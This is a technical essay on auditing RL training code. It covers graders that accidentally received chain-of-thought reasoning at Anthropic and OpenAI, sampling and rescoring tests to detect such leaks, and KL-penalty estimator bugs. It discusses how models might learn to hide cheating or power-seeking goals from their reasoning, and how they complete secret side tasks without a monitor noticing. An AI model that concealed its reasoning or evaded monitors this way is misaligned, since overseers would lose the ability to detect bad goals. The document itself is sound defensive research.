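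An ordinary grader can apply the same pressure by accident. Suppose responses A and B both pass a task by editing the tests, but only A's reasoning mentions the edit, and responses C and D fail. The grader should judge only the answer, but it also receives the reasoning and takes 0.2 off A's reward for mentioning the edit. The rewards are then 0.8, 1, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.45, so the mean-centred advantage is +0.35 for A and +0.55 for B. The update reinforces both cheating responses, but more strongly the one whose reasoning doesn't mention the edit.

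Dividing by the standard deviation can make a tiny leak matter as much as a large one. If all four answers deserve a reward of 1 and the grader takes 0.2 off A, then A's advantage is −1.73 and the others get +0.58. If the grader takes off only 0.002, the advantages are the same, apart from any small constant the code adds to the standard deviation. These figures are calculated from the formula, not measured. They suggest that testers should check that rewards are exactly equal wherever the grader is deterministic.

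### The exposures at Anthropic

Anthropic's disclosures show how such a policy can fail. In October 2025, Anthropic (2025) completed a pilot report on sabotage risks from its model Claude Opus 4, which the independent evaluator METR reviewed. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a post by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, says that the graders had access to Opus 4's reasoning. This seems to have happened because Anthropic's priorities about whether to avoid it were unclear. Testing the code could not have settled the matter, because nobody had clearly stated the claim to test.

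By December 2025, Anthropic had revised the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, the document that accompanies the model's release, to state that it was continuing its practice of not training on the chain of thought (Anthropic, 2025).

In the *System Card* (2026) for its next model, Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had let the reward depend on the reasoning in fewer than 0.01% of training episodes. These episodes occurred disproportionately late in training, and all of them involved a simulated user asking for a long report on a topic related to misuse. In a separate sabotage risk report on Opus 4.6, also from February, Anthropic wrote that it did not train models in ways that would directly encourage their reasoning to look any particular way.

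Two months later, in its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic disclosed a larger fault. Reward code had access to the reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. In some cases this code included preference models, which are networks that score responses. The fault occurred in three parts of the training mix: operating a computer through its graphical interface, office tasks, and a small set of science and mathematics environments (families of tasks together with the code that runs and scores them). The same error had affected the training of Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

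Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) quotes newer estimates from Anthropic's August 2026 report. The estimated share of exposed episodes is 5.1% for Mythos Preview, 0.2% for Opus 4.6, 1.4% for Opus 4.7, 0.27% for Opus 4.8, and 2.7% for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. These figures count exposed episodes that Anthropic actually trained on, which may explain part of the drop from 8%. Mowshowitz treats them as lower bounds. In the quoted passage, Anthropic admits that it more than once believed almost all the leaks were gone, then found others.

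It is hard to tell how much harm the exposures did. In April, Anthropic did not know whether they had significantly affected Mythos Preview's reasoning. One suggestive result came from SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing. In episodes with long reasoning, Mythos Preview succeeded about 3.8% of the time, compared with about 0% for earlier models. The exposures may not have caused this increase, because Mythos Preview was also more capable in general. By August, according to Mowshowitz's summary, Anthropic believed the exposures had substantially reduced how well a monitor could rely on Mythos Preview's reasoning, although it saw no evidence that the reasoning had become less faithful.

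Anthropic had other checks, but they were designed for different problems. Before training, it examined environments for exploitable rewards and for prompts that did not match their rewards, and it fixed many faults. During training, a monitor read the episodes. In Anthropic's test on realistic reward hacks, a key component of this monitor detected about 90% of them. But a monitor that reads what the model did is unlikely to detect this leak, because the evidence is in the input to the reward function, and an episode looks the same whether or not that input included the model's reasoning.

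### Reading the inputs and editing the reasoning

Redwood Research proposed two ways to find such a leak. The first is to have a person read 100 random samples of the exact input to the reward function or reward model. That person must know that the chain of thought is not supposed to be there, and Redwood suspects that miscommunication about this may have been part of the problem. The second is to change only the chain of thought in random episodes, rescore them, and see whether the reward changes.

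The edit-and-rescore test is a metamorphic relation in the full sense, although Redwood does not use the term. Redwood describes it in a single sentence and reports no results from it. A working version could go like this:

1. Take a stored episode and recompute its reward without changing anything. This confirms that the stored inputs are complete and shows how much the reward varies by itself.
2. Replace the text of the reasoning, leaving the markers around it intact so that the code can still find the answer.
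3. Rescore the episode with the same grader, the same instructions to the grader and, where possible, the same seed.
4. Compare the rewards.
5. Restore the reasoning, replace the correct answer with a wrong one, and rescore again. This time the reward should fall.

The last step, substituting a wrong answer, checks that the test can fail. If the scoring code stores each episode's reward and looks it up by episode number, every edit to the reasoning will leave the reward unchanged. Substituting a wrong answer will also leave it unchanged, which shows that the test isn't working.

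Different edits expose different leaks. If the reward includes a penalty on the number of reasoning tokens, deleting the reasoning would reveal it, but swapping in reasoning of the same length from another episode would not. To find a grader that punishes admissions of cheating, the tester should insert an admission, such as a sentence about editing the tests. A generator can supply many kinds of edit, and when one changes the reward, shrinking can reduce it to the sentence or phrase responsible.

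The length penalty also shows why the claim needs exact wording. Baker and colleagues mention cost as one reason developers might shorten reasoning. A developer might reasonably hide the content of the reasoning from the grader and still penalize its length, but that would violate the relation above. If the developer means to allow a length penalty, the relation should be required only for reasoning texts of equal length.

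Reading the inputs used to compute the reward shows whether they included the reasoning (exposure), while editing the reasoning and rescoring shows whether the reward changes with it (dependence). A program that receives the whole transcript but only runs unit tests on the final code is exposed but not dependent. It would pass the rescoring check, and training on its rewards would put no pressure on the reasoning. It would still be worth repairing, because a colleague might later replace it with a language model that reads everything it receives. Anthropic's 8% measures exposure, so the reasoning could have changed the reward in a smaller share of episodes.

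Rescoring can also find leaks that someone reading the grader's input would miss. For example, the grader may receive a summary of the episode from another model that read the reasoning. The grader's input then contains nothing recognizable as chain of thought, but editing the reasoning could still change the summary and therefore the reward. To catch this, the tester has to rerun every scoring step after the model's response, not just the final grader.

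If the grader is a language model, the reward may vary even when nothing else has changed, so the tester has to look for differences larger than this noise. Redwood expects that an automated comparison could usually find them.

### How many episodes to check

If a share p of all episodes is exposed, the chance that n random episodes contain none of them is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If a fault affects 8% of episodes, the chance of missing it in a sample of 100 is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 0.0002. If it affects 0.01% of episodes, the upper limit Anthropic gave for the small leak in Opus 4.6, the chance of finding it in 100 episodes is about 1%. The table applies the same calculation to the published rates.

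| Share exposed | Model and date of estimate | Chance that 100 random episodes miss it | Episodes needed for a 95% chance of catching it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8% | Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 0.02% | 36 |
| 5.1% | Mythos Preview, August 2026 | 0.5% | 58 |
| 2.7% | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, August 2026 | 6% | 110 |
| 1.4% | Opus 4.7, August 2026 | 24% | 213 |
| 0.27% | Opus 4.8, August 2026 | 76% | about 1,100 |
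| 0.2% | Opus 4.6, August 2026 | 82% | about 1,500 |
| 0.01% | Opus 4.6, February 2026 (upper limit) | 99% | about 30,000 |

If a small fraction p of episodes contain a leak, a developer needs to sample about 3/p episodes at random for a 95% chance of finding at least one. According to a news item on the investing platform Webull, Anthropic's new controls aim to bring exposure below 0.1%. By the same rule, supporting that figure with 95% confidence would take about 3,000 random episodes with no leaks.

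At the reported rate of 8%, 100 samples would probably have caught the large fault in Mythos Preview, as Redwood says. But if the August estimate of 0.2% for Opus 4.6 is right, 100 random samples from that model would probably have missed the fault. Redwood's later review of the OpenAI case gives the 8% figure for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 as well, but Anthropic's April report gives it only for Mythos Preview.

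The formula also assumes that the reader recognizes every leak. If a tired or poorly briefed reader notices only half of them, a leak in 8% of episodes is as hard to detect as one in 4%, and the chance of missing it in 100 episodes rises from 0.02% to 1.7%. Overlooking a leak matters more when leaks are rare, because the sample may contain only one. Reading 30,000 inputs carefully isn't practical, so rare leaks call for rescoring, which a program can do overnight, or searching each grader input for text from that episode's reasoning.

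### Sampling by environment

A better way to find rare leaks is to sample by environment. The larger leak at Anthropic was confined to three parts of the training mix and the smaller one to a single type of request, whereas the formula treats exposed episodes as spread evenly over the run. Leaks would cluster this way if the mistake were in an environment's scoring code, since the same faulty code would score every episode from that environment.

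Suppose a run uses 500 environments, and one of them supplies 0.01% of the episodes and always passes the model's reasoning to its grader. Random sampling needs about 30,000 episodes for a 95% chance of finding that environment. Sampling one episode from each environment is certain to find it, and takes only 500 episodes. If the environment leaks the reasoning in only half of its episodes, for instance when the model uses a certain tool, sampling five episodes from each environment (2,500 in total) gives a 97% chance of finding the leak.

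The same reasoning applies to stages of training. Redwood suggests auditing the most influential parts of training especially carefully, such as the end, where the small leak in Opus 4.6 was concentrated. If all the exposed episodes in a run fall in its last tenth, the rate there is ten times the overall rate, and a sample from that tenth can be ten times smaller than one from the whole run.

Sampling by environment also lets the developer test before training. Redwood points out that a leak is harder to catch before any production model has been trained, because the developer may not yet have a representative sample of the environments. Testing each environment individually avoids this problem, since each test needs only the scoring code and a few responses, which an older model can supply. The developer can require every new environment to pass before it enters the training mix, and repeat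 the test whenever someone changes code that several environments share.

This would address what Redwood speculates was the underlying cause, that many groups were building environments in parallel and nobody was responsible for keeping the reasoning out of all of them. Redwood also gives rough estimates of the work involved. It thinks that noticing the fault in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 should have taken a few person-hours, and that a process to catch most faulty environments before use would have taken a couple of person-weeks.

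A tester who samples the same number of episodes from every environment has to weight each environment's result by its share of all episodes to get the overall rate of exposure.

### The OpenAI case

OpenAI turned out to have a problem similar to Anthropic's, although Redwood's post on Anthropic had praised OpenAI for apparently keeping such pressure off its models' reasoning. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* recounts that OpenAI built a system that automatically detects training on the chain of thought, ran it on past training runs, and found that some graders had received the reasoning. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of trajectories, so a random sample of 100 would have had a 22% chance of containing none of them.

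OpenAI argued that the exposure had probably done little harm, and the review assesses two lines of evidence for this. First, access to the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the graders' rewards. Second, monitorability, a score for how well a reader can detect misbehavior from the reasoning, stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training. OpenAI also repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant and found the score unaffected, but it did not repeat the training for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

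The comparison of rewards is close to an invariance test, but its baseline could hide a small effect. OpenAI compared graders that could see the reasoning with graders that could not, and they agreed about as often as two graders without the reasoning whose prompts differed slightly. The reviewer supposes that rewording the prompt might by itself produce disagreement in 3% of cases. If access to the reasoning changed another 1% of scores, that effect could go unnoticed. A sharper test would use the same prompt both times and change only the reasoning. The reviewer also asks for the average difference between rewards given with and without the reasoning, divided by the standard deviation of rewards during training, which would be more informative.

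In a training run of ten trillion tokens, the size the reviewer supposes, a 1% effect on 1.5% of trajectories would still leave up to 1.5 billion affected tokens. That might exceed the training in almost all published research on how quickly graded reasoning deteriorates. OpenAI ran its own experiments on this question, and all but one had more affected samples than any of the released models. The reviewer finds these experiments compelling for the properties they measured, such as how confident the reasoning sounds, but notes that other properties might change at different speeds.

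One of the reviewer's scenarios is particularly hard to rule out. Suppose the model mentions a goal of gaining power in 0.1% of the affected trajectories, and the grader lowers the reward only in those cases. Since 1.5% of trajectories were affected, that would be 15 in a million. (The review gives a figure ten times as large, apparently by mistake.) Over a long training run, the model might learn to stop mentioning the goal while the rest of its reasoning stayed the same. The graders would still agree on almost all trajectories, and the monitorability score would not change. OpenAI staff told the reviewer that they considered this unlikely but could not share their reasons.

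The reviewer mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis and estimates that the evidence removes 80% of the extra concern about deploying the models that news of the exposure would otherwise have caused. The reviewer puts the chance that the exposure taught the models to suppress mentions of power-seeking goals or similarly worrying things at perhaps 3%. Even if it did, the reviewer expects the models' reasoning would probably still reveal an attempt at a damaging action, and the greater loss would be of early evidence that a model has bad goals.

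This judgement depends on some trust in OpenAI, which gave Redwood an early draft and added answers to Redwood's most important questions. The reviewer thinks the case would not convince a reader who suspected OpenAI of choosing its evidence selectively.

### Pressure that does not pass through the reward

Even if a reward function passes every invariance test, training on it can still change what the reasoning reveals, because the same weights produce the reasoning and the answer. If a grader sees only the answers and scores reassuring ones higher, training makes reassuring answers more likely, but it may also make the reasoning more reassuring. Researchers call this spillover. The edit-and-rescore test cannot detect it, because the reward depends only on the answer.

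Anthropic describes one way this could happen. Mythos Preview occasionally writes text that resembles its reasoning in the part of the response meant for the user, where grading is allowed. Training that makes such passages more user-friendly may carry over to the hidden reasoning and lead the model to disclose fewer secrets there. An appendix to Redwood's first post guesses that Anthropic's models put significantly less of their thinking into words than OpenAI's do, and that much of this is due to training that affects the reasoning indirectly, with relatively little due to the accidental exposures. The review of the OpenAI case also considers it very plausible that spillover matters more than the small amount of accidental grading, and warns outside activists and company staff against focusing too much on the accidental grading.

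Other influences on the reasoning bypass the reward function. A KL penalty that covers the reasoning tokens acts on them directly. Before reinforcement learning, Mythos Preview also learned from transcripts of earlier Claude models, and some of those transcripts had passed through filters that could read the reasoning. The earlier models had themselves learned from older ones, going back to models with some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. A test of the reward function would not run the filters, but a tester could apply the edit-and-rescore idea to a filter by changing the reasoning in a transcript and checking whether the filter still keeps the transcript.

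When a monitor finds a hack by reading the model's reasoning, developers repair the environment so that the hack no longer works. Baker and colleagues raise the possibility that repeated repairs gradually favor silent cheating, because hacks the model does not mention are more likely to survive. They had found no evidence of this effect. If it does occur, the reward function would pass the invariance test before and after every repair.

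## Checking that the update follows the stated objective: the KL penalty

Even if a reward function passes every invariance test, the training code can still compute the wrong update from its rewards. The KL penalty is a good place to check for this because its objective is stated as a formula, so a tester can compute the correct update exactly for a small enough model. Several common implementations of the penalty do not produce that update, and one of them can push the model away from the reference policy.

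### Estimating the divergence from samples

The divergence in the penalty, KL(π ‖ π_ref), is called the reverse KL divergence, and it averages log π − log π_ref over responses from the current policy. The forward KL divergence, KL(π_ref ‖ π), swaps the two policies and averages over responses from the reference. A language model has far too many possible responses to average over all of them, so training code estimates the divergence from the few it has sampled. Let r be the reference policy's probability for a response divided by the current policy's probability for it. (In this section r is always this ratio, never a reward.) Two popular estimators are

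K1 = −log r and K3 = r − 1 − log r.

K1 is the quantity inside the average. K3 adds r − 1, which averages to zero over responses from the current policy, so both estimators are unbiased, meaning they give the true divergence on average. K3 usually varies less from sample to sample and, unlike K1, is never negative.

The code can put the KL estimate in the reward or in the loss. If it goes in the reward, the code subtracts β times the estimate from the response's reward and treats the result as a fixed number. If it goes in the loss, the code adds β times the estimate to the loss, and automatic differentiation computes the gradient. Early training from human feedback used K1 in the reward, while GRPO popularized K3 in the loss.

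### Why a correct estimate can give a wrong gradient

*On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) showed that differentiating an unbiased estimate of the KL divergence generally gives the wrong gradient. Tang and Munos found this mistake in open-source projects, including TRL, and in the published pseudocode for GRPO.

The divergence depends on the model's weights in two ways. Changing the weights changes the estimate K for each response, and it also changes how often each response comes up. By the product rule,

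gradient of KL = average of ∇K + average of (K × ∇log π).

Placing the estimate in the loss produces only the average of ∇K, because automatic differentiation treats the sampled responses as fixed. Placing it in the reward produces only the average of K × ∇log π, because a policy-gradient update multiplies any reward by ∇log π. Each placement therefore gives the correct gradient only if the term it omits is zero.

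### A model with two responses

The smallest useful example has one prompt, two possible responses and a single weight θ. This weight is the logit, and it sets the probability p of response A by the same formula as in the earlier toy model. Suppose training has raised p to 0.8, while the reference policy gives each response a probability of 0.5. The numbers in this example are calculated, not taken from a training run.

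| | Response A | Response B | Average under the current policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Current probability | 0.8 | 0.2 | |
| Reference probability | 0.5 | 0.5 | |
| Ratio r | 0.625 | 2.5 | 1 |
| K1 | 0.470 | −0.916 | 0.193 |
| K3 | 0.095 | 0.584 | 0.193 |
| ∇log π | 0.2 | −0.8 | 0 |

The true divergence is 0.193, and both estimators average to it. Its exact gradient is

p(1 − p) × [log(0.8/0.5) − log(0.2/0.5)] = 0.16 × 1.386 = 0.222.

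Since the optimizer steps against the gradient, a positive value lowers θ and moves the model back toward 0.5. The four versions of the penalty give these averages:

- K1 in the reward: 0.8 × 0.470 × 0.2 + 0.2 × (−0.916) × (−0.8) = 0.222.
- K1 in the loss: ∇K1 equals ∇log π, because the reference policy is fixed, so the average is 0.
- K3 in the loss: ∇K3 equals (1 − r) × ∇log π, so the average is 0.8 × 0.375 × 0.2 + 0.2 × (−1.5) × (−0.8) = 0.300.
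- K3 in the reward: 0.8 × 0.095 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.584 × (−0.8) = −0.078.

Only K1 in the reward matches the exact gradient. K1 in the loss has no effect on average, and K3 in the reward pushes the model further from the reference.

The table of responses shows why subtracting K3 from the reward pushes the model away from the reference. To return to the reference, the model has to give response B more often. K1 is negative for B, so subtracting it raises B's reward. K3 is positive for both responses and larger for B, so subtracting it lowers B's reward more than A's, and the model gives B even less often. The effect resembles that of the 2019 sign error, although the signs in the code are correct.

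For each estimator, the gradients from the two placements add up to the exact gradient (0.222 + 0 for K1 and −0.078 + 0.300 for K3). Code that puts K3 in both places is therefore correct, at least when the responses come from the current model.

### Three relations

A tester can check a KL penalty with three relations, each stricter than the one before:

1. With the task reward switched off, the penalty alone must move the model whenever it differs from the reference.
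2. That movement must lower the divergence.
3. The average gradient must equal the exact gradient.

The table shows which versions pass in the two-response model. Its last column gives the divergence, initially 0.193, after one step of gradient descent with a learning rate of 1.

| Version | Average gradient | Moves the model | Lowers the divergence | Equals the exact gradient | Divergence after one step |
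| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| K1 in the reward | 0.222 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0.145 |
| K3 in the loss | 0.300 | Yes | Yes | No | 0.128 |
| K3 in the reward | −0.078 | Yes | No | No | 0.210 |
| K1 in the loss | 0 | No | No | No | 0.193 |

The tester should run the developer's own penalty code on the small model rather than reimplement the formula. The tester can estimate the gradient of the exact divergence without deriving it by computing the divergence at a slightly higher and a slightly lower θ, then dividing the difference by the distance between the two θ values.

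The averages must be exact as well. In a model with two responses, the tester can run the code on each response and weight the results by their probabilities. With sampling, even the easiest relation would fail. In a batch of four sampled responses, K1 in the loss gives gradients of 0.2 for each A and −0.8 for each B, and no combination of four adds up to zero, so the penalty would appear to move the model in every batch, although the movements cancel over many batches. Telling 0.300 from 0.222 also takes many samples. The typical chance error for K3 in the loss is about 0.22 with four responses and about 0.014 with 1,000.

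Checking the penalty's value instead of its gradient would be misleading here. K1 and K3 have the correct average value in either placement, so all four versions would pass. A third estimator, K2 = (log r)²/2, would fail because it averages 0.172 instead of 0.193, even though differentiating it gives exactly the right gradient, 0.222. Tang and Munos point this out, and Kezhao Liu proves that K2 in the loss is equivalent to K1 in the reward when the responses come from the current model.

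Tang and Munos also make an argument that works as a metamorphic relation for models too large to solve exactly. Because r − 1 averages to zero, multiplying the r − 1 in K3 by any number m leaves the estimate unbiased, so changing m should make no difference on average. With the estimate in the loss, however, the average gradient in the two-response model is 0.3 × m. It is 0 for K1 (m = 0) and 0.300 for K3 (m = 1), and at m = −1 the penalty pushes the model away from the reference. Tang and Munos conclude that the restraining effect of K3 in the loss is incidental, since all of it comes from a term that was added only to reduce noise.

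### Why one chosen case is not enough

A tester who picks one example by hand could easily miss the worst of these faults. Suppose the reference gives response A a probability of 0.2 and the current model gives it 0.3. The exact gradient is 0.113, but putting K3 in the reward gives 0.013. The penalty is far too weak, but it pushes in the right direction, so it satisfies the first two relations.

Whether K3 in the reward pushes the policy in the right direction depends on whether the current policy or the reference is more certain. If the reference probability is 0.2, K3 pushes in the right direction while the current probability is between 0.2 and about 0.66, and in the wrong direction everywhere else. If the reference probability is 0.5, it always pushes in the wrong direction. Training usually makes a model more certain, so K3 is likely to push in the wrong direction often in practice.

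A generator that draws both probabilities at random between 0 and 1 finds the problem quickly. K3 in the reward gives an update in the wrong direction for about 61% of these pairs, so the chance that ten random pairs all miss the fault is less than one in ten thousand. Shrinking would then reduce a failing pair to a simple one, such as a current logit of 1 and a reference logit of 0.

The least informative test case is one where the current model equals the reference, though it is the most natural one to pick by hand because training usually starts there. In that case r is 1 for every response, so the exact gradient and the average gradient of each of the four versions are all zero. Pairs that are merely close also do little to distinguish K3 in the loss from the correct version. At 0.55 against a reference of 0.5, K3 in the loss gives a gradient of 0.0500 and the correct version gives 0.0497,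 so a test with a tolerance of 1% would accept both. The generator should therefore include pairs that are far apart, since the penalty matters most when the model has drifted.

Tang and Munos found the same faults in a larger toy model, with 100 possible outcomes, which is still small enough to compute the exact gradient. As they increased the number of samples, the correct version's error kept shrinking, while the errors of K1 and K3 in the loss levelled off. When they trained on the penalty alone, K3 in the loss lowered the divergence, but more slowly than the exact gradient did. With K1 in the loss, the divergence rose, probably because the updates average to zero but still make the weights drift randomly.

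### What happened in language models

*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) tested all four versions in a toy model and then in full training runs. The toy model generates sequences of zeros and ones, and the probability of each new digit depends on how many ones came before. It has two weights, and its exact gradient has a closed form. In 200 trials of 1,000 sequences each, all the estimators gave the right divergence on average, but only K1 in the reward gave the right gradient. K3 in the reward had the largest bias.

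They then trained two language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on mathematics problems, with β at 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. The results largely followed the arithmetic:

| Version | Two-response model | Training of the language models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| K1 in the reward | Correct | Stable |
| K3 in the loss | Right direction, wrong size | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | No effect on average | Often unstable |
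| K3 in the reward | Wrong direction | Partial or complete collapse at every β |

With K1 in the loss, Llama's training was unstable at every penalty strength except 0.1. Qwen's training was more stable, and where it stayed stable, the model performed about as well as with no penalty, as expected if the penalty's gradient averages zero. Shah and colleagues suggest that noise from the K1 term causes the instability. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) reports a similar failure in diffusion language models. With K1, the estimated divergence fell sharply below zero, which is impossible for a true divergence, and the gradient grew uncontrollably. Training was stable with K2.

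Of the two stable versions, K1 in the reward gave better accuracy than K3 in the loss. At β = 0.05, the relative improvement for Qwen averaged 19.06% on questions outside the training subject (college physics, chemistry and biology) and 6.21% on mathematics. For Llama the pattern reversed, with 3.65% on the science questions and 15.94% on mathematics. Only the Qwen result therefore supports the claim that the correct gradient helps most on unfamiliar material. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons on post-training, mentions only a large advantage outside the training domain.

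Putting the estimate in both the reward and the loss also worked. In 150-step runs with Qwen at β = 0.1, all three versions with a correct gradient (K1 in the reward, K1 in both places and K3 in both places) beat K3 in the loss alone. K3 in both places contains the same biased terms as the two faulty versions and performs well only because the biases cancel, which supports the diagnosis.

All of these results measure accuracy, so a developer who uses the penalty to preserve safe behavior would still have to measure that behavior. In the same experiments, accuracy fell as β rose, and on a separate code-reasoning task the model did best with no penalty. Shah and colleagues examined the divergence from the reference and the randomness of the model's output, but neither explained K1's better scores.

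### Biased, but usable

K3 in the loss fails the strictest relation, but it was stable in every run Shah and colleagues report, and many GRPO implementations use it. It works because its average gradient is the exact gradient of a different objective, the forward KL divergence. In the two-response model, that gradient is the current probability minus the reference probability, which is 0.300. With no task reward, minimizing either divergence leads to the same model, because both are zero only when the model matches the reference.

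Once there is a reward, the two objectives lead to different models. Suppose response A earns 1, response B earns 0, the reference gives each with probability 0.5, and β is 0.2. The best policy then gives B 0.7% of the time under the reverse KL penalty and 9% of the time under the forward KL penalty. Forward KL heavily penalizes a policy that almost never gives a response the reference gives often. If B were a refusal that the developer wanted to keep, K3 in the loss might be the better safeguard, even though it doesn't implement the formula in the documentation.

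The difference matters more when the model is further from the reference model. When Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics with β at 0.001, K3 in the loss and the correct gradient gave similar trade-offs between reward and divergence. They suggest this is because the two divergences are almost equal when the policies are close. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one, starting from a large divergence. The correct gradient reduced the divergence, while K3 in the loss barely reduced it.

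Researchers disagree about whether to call this a fault. Tang and Munos call it a bug rather than a design choice. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, treat forward and reverse KL as options and derive the correct loss for each. Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, found that forward KL generally worked better in their experiments. When they trained a small model to answer questions with a search engine, using a more precise estimator that computes part of the divergence exactly, average accuracy was 42.3% with forward KL and 36.4% with reverse KL. Adding a term that encouraged more varied output closed the gap.

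Whether K3 belongs in the loss depends on which divergence the developer claims to minimize. If it is the reverse KL divergence, using K3 is a conceptual error, because the code correctly differentiates an unbiased estimate but the claimed effect does not follow from that. If it is the forward KL divergence, the same code passes an exact-gradient test in this model. The developer should state the formula in the claim, because papers use the names differently. Tang and Munos use "reverse" for the divergence that Shah and colleagues call "forward".

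### Longer responses and grouped rewards

Tests on one-token responses can't reveal every fault, because in a longer response each token affects the ones after it. Suppose a response has two tokens, and the current model and the reference both choose A or B as the first token with equal probability. After A, the current model's probabilities for the second token are 0.8 and 0.2, as in the earlier example, while the reference's are 0.5 and 0.5. After B, the two policies agree. The model could reduce its total divergence by choosing A less often, and the exact gradient for the first token's logit is 0.25 × 0.193, or about 0.048. A penalty computed separately for each token gives that logit a gradient of zero, because the two policies agree about the first token. This happens even with K2 in the loss, which passes every single-token test.

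Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, argue that the usual GRPO penalty has this defect and add the divergence of all later tokens to each token's penalty. Zhang and Ba argue instead that penalizing a token for everything that follows does not help in long chains of reasoning, and they recommend a separate penalty for each token in the loss. On the search tasks, a method that penalized whole sequences reached 10.6%, compared with 31.2% for ordinary GRPO. But K1 in the reward also penalizes whole sequences, and it succeeded in the runs by Shah and colleagues. The tasks, models, reference policies and penalty strengths all differed, so neither result settles which objective is better. A relation can only test whether the code follows the objective the developer chose.

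*What Broke & Why* recommends recording the estimator and its placement for every run, and moving the penalty into the reward until libraries correct K3. But Yao and colleagues identify a problem with that move when the algorithm is GRPO. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so if the penalty is already part of the reward, the division rescales it too.

If every response in a group passes the task, only the penalty then makes their rewards differ. As with the grader that could see the reasoning, a tiny difference counts as much as a large one, so a β of 0.001 changes the advantages as much as a β of 1. But in a group with both passes and failures, a β of 0.001 has almost no effect. Yao and colleagues avoid this problem by computing the advantages from the task reward alone and subtracting the penalty afterwards. Shah and colleagues avoided it in their main experiments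 because they subtracted the average reward of the other responses without dividing by the standard deviation. A developer who copies their setting into GRPO should rerun the exact-gradient test on the final advantages.

### Responses from an older copy of the model

All of this arithmetic assumes that the current model wrote the responses, which is often false in large training runs. To save time, developers make several updates with one big batch of responses, or let some machines keep generating responses while others update the weights. In both cases, an older copy of the model wrote the responses.

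Suppose the older copy gave A a probability of 0.6 and B 0.4. As before, the current model gives them 0.8 and 0.2 and the reference gives them 0.5 and 0.5, so the exact gradient is still 0.222. If the code ignores the difference between the copies, the averages change as follows.

| Version | Responses from the current model | Responses from the older copy, uncorrected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| K1 in the reward | 0.222 | 0.350 |
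| K3 in the loss | 0.300 | 0.525 |
| K3 in the reward | −0.078 | −0.175 |
| K1 in the loss | 0 | −0.200 |

None of the versions is correct any longer. K1 in the loss now affects the model, but by pushing it away from the older copy's responses, regardless of the reference model. The logged value is also wrong, with K3 averaging 0.291 instead of 0.193. PyTorch's documentation page *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate* warns that K3 no longer estimates either KL divergence when the responses come from another source.

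An importance weight corrects this. It is the current model's probability for a token divided by the older copy's, which here is 1.33 for A and 0.5 for B. Multiplying each response's contribution to the gradient by its weight recovers the values that responses from the current model would give. Zhang and colleagues found that GRPO's KL term lacks this weight.

When K3 is in the loss, the effect of the weight depends on whether the code differentiates it. If the code treats the weight as a fixed number, K3 in the loss again gives 0.300. If the code also differentiates the weight, the result is 0.222, the exact gradient of the reverse KL divergence, because the derivative of the weight supplies the term that is otherwise missing. The logged penalty is identical in both cases. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), which describes an open model, multiplies K3 by this weight and reports that the gradient becomes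 unbiased and convergence more stable. Zhang and Ba use the same method when the responses are fresh, multiplying K3 by a factor that always equals 1 but has a nonzero derivative.

The correction is harder for whole sequences because an exact weight would multiply the ratios of all the tokens, and over thousands of tokens that product varies wildly. Practical code uses a separate weight for each token or no weight, so according to Shah and colleagues all four versions are biased in this setting. They tested the four versions by training Qwen3-4B on arithmetic puzzles with three levels of delay between generating responses and using them. Where training was unstable without a penalty, K1 in the reward and K3 in the loss kept it stable. Training with the other two versions was again unstable. When they trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics with delayed responses, the model trained with K1 in the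 reward again scored higher than the one trained with K3 in the loss.

To cover this case, the generator has to produce the current policy, the reference policy and the older copy. If the older copy always equals the current policy, every weight is 1 and the test can't detect a missing weight. The toy responses also need at least two tokens, because the averaging bug in TRL's GRPO code has no effect on one-token responses.

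## Reversing the sign and looking for the mirror image

The sign error at OpenAI in 2019 was hard to see because it reversed two things at once. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained GPT-2, an early language model, to continue passages from books in a positive and happy tone. Human labelers picked the best of four continuations, a reward model learned to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning then maximized

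R = r − β × K, with K = log(π/ρ).

Here r is the reward model's score and ρ is the reference policy, the model that training started from. The KL penalty, β × K, is part of the reward.

While reorganizing the code, the team introduced a bug that reversed the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty. The model stayed fluent and learned to write whatever labelers rated lowest. Labelers had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the opening passage was innocent. The team was asleep and noticed the bug only after training had finished.

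### Why two flips were harder to see than one

Ziegler and colleagues note that reversing the reward would usually produce incoherent text. Under the formula, code that lowers R instead of raising it rewards the policy for moving away from ρ, which would make its output incoherent. If the code also adds the KL term to r instead of subtracting it, the two mistakes cancel for that term, so the policy is still penalized for moving away from ρ, but r stays reversed. This explanation is inferred from the formula and the fluent output.

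| KL term in R | Effect of training on R | What the policy maximizes | Likely output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Subtracted (correct) | Raises it (correct) | r − βK | Fluent, highly rated |
| Subtracted | Lowers it | −r + βK | Gibberish |
| Added | Raises it | r + βK | Drifts into gibberish |
| Added | Lowers it | −r − βK | Fluent, rated as low as possible |

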